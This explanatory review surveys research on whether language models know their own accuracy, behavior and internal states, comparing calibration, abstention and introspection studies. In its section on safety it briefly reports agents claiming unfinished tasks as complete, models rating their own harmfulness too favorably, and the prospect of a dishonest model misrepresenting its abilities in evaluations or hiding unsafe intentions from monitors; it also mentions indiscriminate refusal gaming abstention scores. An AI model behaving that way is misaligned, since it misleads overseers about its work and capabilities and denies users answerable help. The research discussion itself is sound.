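# Why studies of language model self-knowledge reach conflicting conclusions

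## What does it mean to say that a language model knows something about itself?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and users can ask them how sure they are of an answer, what they would do in some situation, or why they picked one option over another. Researchers use "self-knowledge" to mean any correct information a model has about its own answers, behavior or internal states. Some research groups report that models know what they know, can predict their own behavior or can notice changes in their internal states. Others, often using nearly the same words, report that models can't do these things.

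"Knowing", in most of this work, carries no claim about consciousness. It means that a model has some piece of information about itself and can put it to use, usually by stating it. (Whether information counts if the model has it but cannot state it is one of the things researchers disagree about.)

### How a language model produces text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the words "So long and thanks for", the model in its example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it drew "all", the word "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps to produce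 a whole reply. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the German *Trägheit* takes three), so these numbers are called token probabilities. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. At a low temperature the program nearly always draws the most likely token, and at a high one it draws unlikely tokens more often.

A language model can answer questions because it predicts likely next tokens, and its training text contains many questions followed by their answers. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token. If the user then asks "Are you sure?", the model produces its reply the same way. "I am 90% sure" is a plausible continuation of the conversation, but it may or may not be connected to how the model arrived at "Charles Darwin".

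A neural network turns the input text into output probabilities through a very long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Training sets the network's weights, numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, for each text it processes. People can't interpret activations just by looking at them, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict some piece of information, such as whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the solution from the model, and that the model may not use the information a probe finds.

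Models also differ in how far their training has gone. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe post-training in three stages. Developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses where a person or another model preferred one, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Researchers who study self-knowledge use it a lot, often to give a model a new habit and then ask the model about that habit.

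### Three different claims

The claim that a model has self-knowledge may mean that it can tell whether its own answer is right. Suppose a user asks an assistant what year a certain bridge opened, gets "1932", and asks how likely that is to be correct. A good reply would be something like 95% if the model has solid information and 40% if it has guessed. Researchers call this number stated confidence, to distinguish it from confidence they compute from token probabilities, and they measure its calibration and discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. Kadavath and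 colleagues (2022) found good calibration on multiple-choice questions. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models were mostly overconfident when asked to state their confidence in words, and Yin and colleagues (2023) found that models were worse than people at recognizing questions they could not answer.

A different claim is that a model can describe its own behavior. A teacher might ask an assistant whether it would stick to a correct answer if a student insisted the answer was wrong. The assistant will probably say yes. To check, someone has to set up the situation many times and count how often the assistant sticks to its answer. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models could describe habits they had picked up in fine-tuning, even though no training example described those habits.

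The claim may also be about internal states. When an assistant picks one of five apartments and is asked why, it may mention the low rent, but the rent may have played no part in the computation. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option always came first. The models followed that pattern on new questions but gave other reasons for their choices. Concept injection is a more direct test, in which researchers add a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Jack Lindsey, who introduced the test, reported that models sometimes notice the change.

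A model could have any one of these abilities without the others. A model whose confidence on trivia questions closely matches its accuracy might still be wrong about how it behaves under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. It answered 0% for every exam subject, but the measured rates varied by subject. A model might also describe its behavior fairly well just from training text about how AI assistants behave, with no information about its internal states.

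A model can also report on its internal states without having other kinds of self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of nine short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", altered the activations at one of them without changing the words, and asked which sentence had changed. The 32-billion-parameter base model of the OLMo 3 family picked the right one 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But the task doesn't require the model to judge a trivia answer or predict its own behavior, and Rubin and colleagues warn against inferring any broader access from the result.

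Their experiment also shows that the claim about internal states needs splitting further, because a model can contain information that it cannot report. Early in the same model's training, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. The finished base model scored 89.6% when the researchers made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made an equally strong change six layers later. Researchers who had run only the second version would have judged the model much less capable.

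### Being accurate and having privileged access

A model's description of itself can be correct without containing anything an outsider could not have worked out. Philosophers discuss the human version of this issue as privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger. A person knows she is hungry without observing her own behavior, while everyone else has to go by her face, her words or a physiological measurement. For language models, the paper proposes a strict definition, which requires that the model can recover the information because its internal states encode it, and that an outside observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably do so.

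Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, is a good test case. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. This looks like introspection, since the text doesn't state the temperature. Song and colleagues (2025) then asked models for "crazy" sentences and for "factual" ones. The models generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, more or less regardless of the real setting. A different model given the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well. So the models based their reports on the style of the writing, which any reader can see.

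Blandfort and Pawar applied similar reasoning to behavior. They measured how twelve model configurations from six laboratories behaved on nine evaluations, asked the models to predict their own rates, and scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behavior and 0 means no relation. Models that had only a description of the situation scored 0.04, and those that also received the exact test questions scored 0.24. But the models' answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28, and the other models' predictions about themselves scored 0.35 when compared with a given model's behavior. Any accuracy therefore seems to have come from general information about AI assistants. On some evaluations, though, the models all behave much alike, so there is little specific to one model for it to know. The result is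 stronger evidence where models differ a lot, as they do in following the rules of a customer-service job.

The same worry applies to confidence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that a model will be more reliable if it assigns low confidence to every question that looks hard, but that this doesn't require self-knowledge, because an outsider could spot those questions too. Irrelevant cues can also affect people's confidence. The same paper cites an experiment by Rhodes and Castel in which participants were more confident of remembering words they had seen in large print.

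Some researchers add a requirement between accuracy and privileged access. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) follows Lindsey in requiring grounding, meaning that the report causally depends on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. An accurate report may not be grounded, a concern that *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) credits to Morris and Plunkett. A model that answers "I am processing English text" whenever anyone asks will nearly always be right, but it would give the same answer whatever was going on inside it. Grounding does not guarantee privileged access either. If a high temperature makes a model produce odd sentences, and the model infers the high temperature from them, its report depends on the setting, but any reader could make the same inference. Song and colleagues argue that only privileged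 access should count as introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that accurate behavior alone often cannot settle the question, and that researchers need evidence about the mechanism.

The best-known studies of privileged access itself reached conflicting results. Binder and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. Song and colleagues found, in a study of grammar, that a model's judgments about sentences matched its own token probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

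### The conflict in brief

| Question | A finding in favor | A finding against |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model tell whether its answer is right? | Kadavath and colleagues: confidence matches accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Xiong and colleagues: stated confidence is mostly too high |
| Can a model tell what it does not know? | Kadavath and colleagues: models can learn to predict whether they know an answer | Yin and colleagues: models do this less well than people |
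| Can a model describe its own behavior? | Betley and colleagues: models describe habits acquired in fine-tuning | Blandfort and Pawar: models predict themselves no better than they predict AI agents in general |
| Does a model have privileged access? | Binder and colleagues: a model predicts itself better than another model can | Song and colleagues: a model's judgments fit its own probabilities no better than other models' |
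| Can a model report its internal states? | Lindsey: models sometimes name an injected concept | Turpin and colleagues: models' explanations leave out what drove the answer |

No row shows the two sides getting different results from the same experiment. For example, Lindsey asked models about a disturbance he had introduced into them, while Turpin and colleagues asked for the reasons behind an ordinary answer. Both findings can be true, and they seem to contradict each other because they share a heading. Closer inspection removes more of the conflict in some rows than in others.

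### Why safety work depends on the answer

The most straightforward use of self-knowledge is deciding when not to answer. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical assistant that should reply "I don't know" and pass the case to a clinician when the evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing. The warning only needs to be accurate, and the clinician has no reason to care whether it came from privileged access or from a learned tendency to doubt questions of that type.

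Relying on a model's account of its own behavior is more demanding. Developers can test only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model will meet, and long tasks that involve tools and several parties are especially expensive to test, so developers may want to ask the model what it would do. They want to learn how this model differs from others, and a description of how AI assistants usually behave won't tell them that, even if it is mostly correct. A model may also describe itself too favorably. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted rates of harmful behavior for themselves that were on average 0.15 lower than the rates they predicted for a generic AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). Reports about finished work can also be wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents reported tasks as complete when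 the state of the computer system showed otherwise.

Self-knowledge also matters for oversight. Liu and colleagues suggest that if models could report their internal states reliably, people could ask them about their beliefs and goals instead of running complicated analyses of activations. But the ability would be dangerous in a dishonest model, which could use it to misrepresent what it can do during an evaluation. Aoki and colleagues raise a related concern that a model able to control its internal states as well as report them might hide unsafe intentions from monitors that read its written reasoning or its activations. Safety researchers therefore cannot treat "no self-knowledge" as the cautious default, because underestimating the ability leads people to trust evaluations that a model may be able to manipulate, just as overestimating it leads them to trust reports that have no basis.

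### What the 2026 survey found

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues published what they describe as the first comprehensive survey of metacognition in language models. Metacognition is psychologists' term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. It is broader than self-knowledge because it includes control, such as switching strategy or deciding to stop. The word has become more common in research on language models since 2023, but Liu and colleagues find that it has no clear definition there. Li and colleagues define it as the ability to evaluate one's competence on the basis of internal representations. Lu and colleagues use "metacognitive confidence" to mean a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Fleig-Goldstein's related term, "meta-reflection", requires a model to maintain its performance by changing strategy when the constraints of a task change.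 Many others use "metacognition" for a model reviewing and revising its output. One team can therefore find metacognition in this last sense while another finds none in Li and colleagues' sense, without the two results contradicting each other.

Liu and colleagues collect mixed findings on nearly every ability. Some groups report that models have no awareness of the limits of their knowledge, while others report that they have some, though often less than people. Models can detect injected concepts in certain scenarios, but this ability is fragile. On a few tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, commercial models' confidence separated right from wrong predictions better than people's confidence did, but experiments of this kind tend to use small samples, some of fewer than 50 examples. Results can also depend on the model's generation. Cash and Oppenheimer found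 that GPT-5 could state how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision, with about the same accuracy as people, but they did not find this ability in the older GPT-4o.

They conclude overall that language models are "not yet capable of robust metacognition". They cite the models' systematic overconfidence, difficulty in judging their own knowledge and performance, fragile introspection and susceptibility to redundant information. As counterevidence, they note that training and prompting can improve these skills, and that a model's metacognition does not simply follow its performance on the task.

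The verdict is probably fair as a description of the average study, but Liu and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on it too heavily. The studies differ in their tasks, prompts, models, temperatures, dataset sizes and elicitation (the procedure for getting a model to show what it knows). Liu and colleagues write that these differences make it difficult to compare results reliably or confirm trends. A single verdict has to average over different questions and over models of very different ages. Van Duijn and colleagues, who reviewed much of the same literature three months later, are more specific. They call the evidence for privileged access mixed and conclude that if models have it at all, it is narrow, unreliable and dependent on how the experimenter sets up the test.

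## Do the studies ask models the same kind of question?

The oldest disagreement in this field is between two papers that asked models different kinds of question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model can spot its own errors on questions that have answers. The less optimistic *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can spot questions that nobody can answer. Because these are different abilities, both results can be true of the same model.

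### Spotting one's own errors

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic mostly studied base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. These models are far less capable than current ones, so the exact results are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers started with multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions. They labeled the options with letters in the prompt and recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. For the largest model, these probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and calibration generally improved with model size.

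Free answers have no letters to read probabilities from, so the researchers used a different method. They had the model answer a question, copied the question and answer into a new prompt, and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability the model gives to "(A)" is called P(True). They tried this on trivia (the TriviaQA dataset), arithmetic, school math problems (GSM8k), short programs (HumanEval) and LAMBADA, where the model fills in a missing word in a story. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. But P(True) was reasonably calibrated only when the prompt included solved examples. Without them, it usually stayed near 50%.

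Their other measure, P(IK), stands for the probability that "I know". It applies to a question before the model has proposed any answer, and the model has to learn it:

1. The researchers drew 30 answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged.
2. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, they put the question in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".
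3. They added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the label from the question alone.

The largest model's P(IK) was 18% for a question about which US state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised P(IK) to 78%, although no training question had come with an article.

The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen one it can't, so guessing gives 0.5. Here a model "can answer" a question if more than half of its 30 answers are right.

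| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School math (GSM8k) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" found that how well a model could predict which questions it would answer correctly depended on the task. A model trained on trivia was very good at separating the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't. On LAMBADA, however, it was not far above guessing, and its P(IK), the estimated probability that it knew the answer, was far too low on nearly every item. Researchers who had tested only LAMBADA would have reported that the model can't tell what it knows.

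### Spotting questions that nobody can answer

Yin and colleagues built a dataset called SelfAware, with 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into five categories: questions that have no scientific consensus, require imagining the future, are purely subjective, involve too many variables, or are philosophical. The researchers gave the questions to twenty models, and a program counted a reply as uncertain if part of it was close enough in meaning to a sentence on a list, such as "The answer is unknown." The models gave no confidence figures, and the score did not depend on whether they answered the answerable questions correctly.

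The score is F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model expressed uncertainty. Precision is the share of the model's expressions of uncertainty that were in response to unanswerable questions. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A model that expressed doubt about every question in SelfAware would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 31%, for an F1 of 47%, so zero is not a sensible baseline.

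GPT-4 scored 75.47%, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. GPT-4's score comes from 100 questions. If that sample had the same mix as the full set, about 31 of them would be unanswerable, and each one GPT-4 missed would lower its recall by about three points. The volunteers were probably better, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

It is also debatable whether this tests self-knowledge. Nobody knows whether there is life elsewhere in the universe, so the right label for that question is the same for every model, whereas the right P(IK) for the rodeo question depends on what each model has learned.

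SelfAware's scoring can penalize a model for recognizing what it doesn't know. GPT-4 got only 42.64% of the answerable questions right. Doubt about the others would often have been reasonable, but SelfAware counts doubt about any answerable question as an error.

### One model, four questions

Suppose a user asks an assistant four questions. The first is what the capital of Australia is, which the assistant can answer. The second is which state opened the rodeo hall of fame, which it can't answer even though the fact was in its training text. The third is whether there is life in other galaxies, which nobody knows. The fourth is when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, which has a false premise because she won two.

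| Question | Assistant's reply | Can it spot its own errors? | Can it spot unanswerable questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | "Canberra", 97% sure | Success: right and confident | Success: no doubt about an answerable question |
| Rodeo hall of fame | "Texas", 90% sure | Failure: wrong and confident | Success: no doubt about an answerable question |
| Life in other galaxies | "Nobody knows" | Left out: no answer to check | Success |
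| Curie's third Nobel Prize | "She won only two" | Left out: no answer to check | Success, if the scorer accepts a correction |

The assistant gets a perfect score for spotting unanswerable questions, even though it was 90% sure of a wrong answer. Replying "I don't know" to the rodeo question would have been better, and would have earned credit on a test of error-spotting. But it would have lowered the assistant's F1 on the first three questions, the kinds that SelfAware covers, from 100% to 67%, because only one of its two expressions of doubt would then concern an unanswerable question.

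The assistant can correct the premise of the Curie question only because it knows how many prizes she won, so its success reflects knowledge about Curie rather than awareness of a gap in its knowledge. The scorer also has to recognize a correction as a good reply. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes instructions for a grading model, with the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" Under those instructions, pointing out the mistaken assumption counts as abstaining, even if the reply then answers a corrected version of the question. A scorer that looked only for "I don't know" would mark the same reply as a failure.

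The test also needs answerable questions, or a model could do well by refusing everything. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) compared several methods on Yin and colleagues' questions, using a small Qwen model. One method refused 98.16% of the unanswerable questions but did poorly on the answerable ones, which the paper reasonably attributes to indiscriminate refusal.

### Difficulty, answer format and subject

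Even among questions of one type, the mix of easy and hard ones can change the result a lot. A model might get 90 of 100 easy questions right, with 90% confidence in each answer, and 10 of 100 hard questions right, with 10% confidence in each. Within either set, its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so the AUROC is 0.5. For the two sets combined, the AUROC is 0.90. The combined score is higher because the model's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, which is useful but doesn't help identify its errors among questions of similar difficulty.

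Very hard questions can make a weak model look good. Kadavath and colleagues noticed this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, so a model that solves 2% of programming problems gets an excellent score of 0.02 by giving every solution 0% confidence. *AwarenessBench* (2026) has a similar problem. It asks models whether they could answer each of 453 expert-level questions and counts a "No" as accurate if the model then fails. A model that can answer only 10% of them would be 90% accurate if it always said "No".

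Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) measured more than general difficulty. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and compared their scores on the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average was higher on the questions that it alone got right, which general difficulty can't explain, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model. The effect is only about six percentage points.

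Answer format also matters. On an ordinary multiple-choice question, a model only has to compare the options, which it can do without judging whether any of them is correct. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely. This is arguably an early sign of the weakness that Yin and colleagues later reported, although the Kadavath paper is the more optimistic of the two. But the models were well calibrated when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, so they didn't generally fail at judging answers one at a time.

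Calibration was also worse when the model had to write out its chosen option instead of giving a letter. With free text, a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of either phrase understates the model's confidence in the answer.

Subject area can matter just as much. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 8 to 93 percentage points depending on the task. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 88 points out of 100 on one confidence task and 41 on another. The second task had twelve short factual questions. The model reported 100% confidence on eleven of them and 95% on the other, but got only eight right.

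Oliveira's gap can't be attributed to the questions alone, though. One task asked for confidence from 1 to 10. The other asked for it from 0 to 100 and deducted up to 30 points from models whose confidence barely varied. The scorer also marked one correct answer wrong because it included a middle initial.

### The same models on several kinds of question

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that cover six reasons not to give a direct answer. The answer may be unknown, subjective or out of date, the question may have a false premise or an unclear intent, or the context may lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much medicine to give. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. The models, which included GPT-4o and o1, are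 now old. Still, questions with unknown answers were the only type they handled well, and SelfAware contains many of them. A model will probably score higher on a benchmark made up of such questions than on one about missing details.

According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), thirteen of the benchmark's partitions concern missing context, so a plain average over partitions mostly reflects that one skill. The version used in that paper has 8,220 prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable. A model that refused every prompt would get an F1 of 62%, compared with 47% on SelfAware, so F1 scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

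Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, set out to replace questions that nobody can answer with questions whose answers are unavailable to the model. They wrote 750 questions of each of four types, covering things they had invented, events after the model's training data ends, obscure facts, and values they had blacked out in documents. The questions about invented things fit this aim poorly, because nobody can answer a question such as when a nonexistent institute was founded. The score rewards caution, avoiding false statements made without hedging, and confidence that matches accuracy.

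Across 14 models, scores on the first three types were strongly correlated (0.82 to 0.95), but scores on the document questions had almost no correlation with the others (-0.21 to 0.02). Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented things and first on documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented things and eleventh on documents. The overall winner also depended on the mix of question types. Claude 5 Sonnet dropped from first to fourth when the researchers gave the four types equal weight in the confidence part of the score.

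With only 14 models, a moderate relation between results for documents and for the other types remains possible. The rankings are also less reliable than they appear, because the program that classified the replies missed many cautious ones, and missed fewer for Claude models than for others. But the document result has an unusually good control, which the other three types lacked. When Şenol and colleagues put the missing values back, the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, so they were not simply refusing to answer questions about documents.

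*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison closest to the original conflict. It gave 18 model configurations more than 3,500 questions and three choices: answer, say that the question lacks a unique answer, or say that the answer is beyond the model's own ability. The unanswerable knowledge questions came from SelfAware. The answerable ones normally require a web search, which the models could not do. The math questions were olympiad problems and simpler problems with a necessary condition missing. One F1 score measures how well a model identifies unanswerable questions, and another measures how well it admits its limits on answerable questions that it fails.

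| Model | Knowledge: unanswerable | Knowledge: beyond the model | Math: unanswerable | Math: beyond the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |

On knowledge questions, all 18 configurations scored higher on unanswerable questions than on their own limits. On math questions, six showed the reverse. For Qwen3-8B, the score differs by 66 points between the two kinds of knowledge question, so a study could report a positive or a negative result depending on which kind it used.

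The 69.8 is less impressive than it looks, because under Ren and colleagues' formula, a model that called every question unanswerable would score 66.7 for unanswerable questions and 0 for its own limits, which is close to Qwen3-8B's result. Their review of individual replies supports this. When asked which joke an editor had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons, models often called the question vague, although it is clear. Such a reply warns the user but gives the wrong reason, so the user may rephrase the question when a web search would have answered it.

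Ren and colleagues' results also limit how much the type of question can explain. On knowledge questions, they found models better at spotting unanswerable questions than their own errors, the reverse of the pattern in the 2022 and 2023 results. Difficulty may be part of the reason, since no configuration got more than a third of their answerable knowledge questions right. The methods also differed. Kadavath and colleagues took confidence from token probabilities or trained the model to predict its own success, whereas Ren and colleagues relied on what the models wrote.

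## Does the result depend on how the model's confidence is obtained?

Researchers obtain a model's confidence in four main ways. For the same model and questions, confidence obtained by one method can separate right answers from wrong ones very well, while another method does no better than guessing.

### One question, four methods

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. The model replied "3, 85%", where 85% is its stated confidence. The other numbers for the robe question below are invented for illustration.

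**Token probabilities.** If the model gave the token "3" a probability of 0.92, its confidence is 92%. Longer answers are harder to score because multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens penalizes length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each come to only 0.35. Researchers can correct for length by taking the tenth root, which gives 0.9, or use only the tokens that contain the final answer. These methods gave very different results when GPT-3 solved school math problems step by step. Xiong and colleagues got an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 52 percentage points with the plain product, 30 with the length correction and 45 with the final-answer tokens. GPT-3 got 52% of the problems right, so the plain product was evidently close to zero for every answer.

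Token probabilities reflect wording as well as truth. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word is a natural continuation but the statement is false.

**Stated confidence.** Researchers simply ask. This works with any chat assistant, including those whose developers don't release token probabilities.

**Agreement among repeated answers.** Researchers ask the robe question five times, at a temperature high enough for the replies to vary. If four replies are "3" and one is "4", the confidence in "3" is 80%. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100%. The researchers calculate this confidence by counting replies, so a good result doesn't show that the model has the same information when it answers only once.

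Researchers can infer a model's confidence from a choice with consequences, without asking for a number. They let the model either answer the robe question or pass it to a teammate who gets 70% of such questions right. To get the most right answers, the model should answer only if its own chance of being right is above 70%. A single choice shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below 70%.

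Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that token probabilities, stated confidence and behavior such as hedging are not interchangeable. A model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on another. Users see only the text, so well-calibrated token probabilities help them only if a developer builds something that uses those probabilities.

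### Tian against Xiong

The best-known disagreement about method began in 2023 with two papers published about a month apart. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested assistants such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on trivia, science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. They found that the models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE).

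Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 on eight datasets covering mathematics, dates, counting, common sense, law and business ethics. Their basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. Most of the ratings were between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of five. The average ECE ranged from 52 points for GPT-3 to 18 for GPT-4, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

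These findings are compatible. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues' main finding concerned the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If token probabilities had an ECE of 40 points and stated confidence had an ECE of 20, stated confidence would be better calibrated, but its calibration would still be poor.

Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities, but only for GPT-3, where token probabilities generally did somewhat better. Tian and colleagues tested assistants, whose post-training can damage the calibration of token probabilities, so they were comparing stated confidence with a weaker baseline.

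The prompts differed too. Tian and colleagues had a prompt that asks for several guesses, each with its own probability. Xiong and colleagues tried this prompt on GPT-3.5, which allows a comparison with the same model and the same questions:

| How the researchers obtained confidence | Law: ECE | Law: AUROC | Business ethics: ECE | Business ethics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 44.3 | 0.505 | 23.4 | 0.552 |
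| Step-by-step prompt | 39.7 | 0.522 | 30.0 | 0.560 |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 16.7 | 0.589 | 12.4 | 0.733 |
| Agreement among five step-by-step answers | 26.0 | 0.656 | 20.7 | 0.790 |

Asking for several guesses cut the ECE on law questions by more than half compared with the plain prompt. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 45.5% to 42.2%, so the improvement came from the confidence ratings. Having to list alternatives plausibly leads the model to assign some probability to them. Several guesses gave the best calibration, but agreement was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the best method also depends on the purpose.

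A lower ECE doesn't always mean that a model has become better at judging its answers. On school math, the step-by-step prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80% and cut its ECE from 66 points to 10. But its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55, which means its ratings became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. ECE fell because the answers improved while the ratings stayed high.

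Both papers were therefore right about what they measured. A 2023 assistant's stated confidence was a better guide than its token probabilities, especially when the prompt asked for alternative answers, but a single stated number could not be taken literally.

### The rating scale

Newer models still tend to give high, round confidence ratings, as models did in 2023. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on exam questions, school math and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 on 68.4% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

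Dai and Wang then changed the rating scale. They scored the ratings by metacognitive efficiency, a ratio meant to show how much of the available information about correctness the ratings capture. The ideal is 1. All six models, and a seventh they added for this comparison, scored highest on a scale from 0 to 20. The gain over the 0 to 100 scale was between 0.03 (GPT-5.2, from 0.92 to 0.95) and 0.08 (Llama-3-8B, from 0.71 to 0.79). Every model scored lowest on a scale from 0 to 5, probably because it is too coarse.

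Unusual ranges caused larger changes. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69 because the models kept giving ratings near the top instead of using the whole range. On a scale from 3 to 38, more than a fifth of the ratings from one small Qwen model were well outside the range.

Some of this may come from the scoring. Dai and Wang counted a rating as high confidence if it was more than 90% of the way up the scale, and repeated the analysis with 95%. A rating of 95 passes the 90% cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100 but fails it on a scale from 60 to 100, where it is only 87.5% of the way up. A model that always wrote "95" would therefore be counted as highly confident on the first scale but not on the second. The position of the cutoff might also explain part of the small advantage of the 0 to 20 scale. The clustering doesn't depend on any cutoff, and it means that a difference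 between "90%" and "95%" may reflect a tendency to write certain numbers.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

If the scale matters, the wording of the prompt might too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods of estimating confidence on eleven models. The methods included token probabilities, stated confidence and probes, but not agreement, because the test itself compares several answers to each question.

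They checked three properties. For the robe question, confidence in "3" should stay the same if someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. It should also stay the same if the answer is "three bolts" instead of "3". But it should change if the answer is "4". Most methods did well on the first two checks and poorly on the last.

Small changes in a prompt's wording are probably a less important source of conflict between studies than changes in what the prompt requests. Xia and colleagues reworded the same request and found that the results stayed steady. The large effects on GPT-3.5 came from changing the request itself, from one answer to several guesses.

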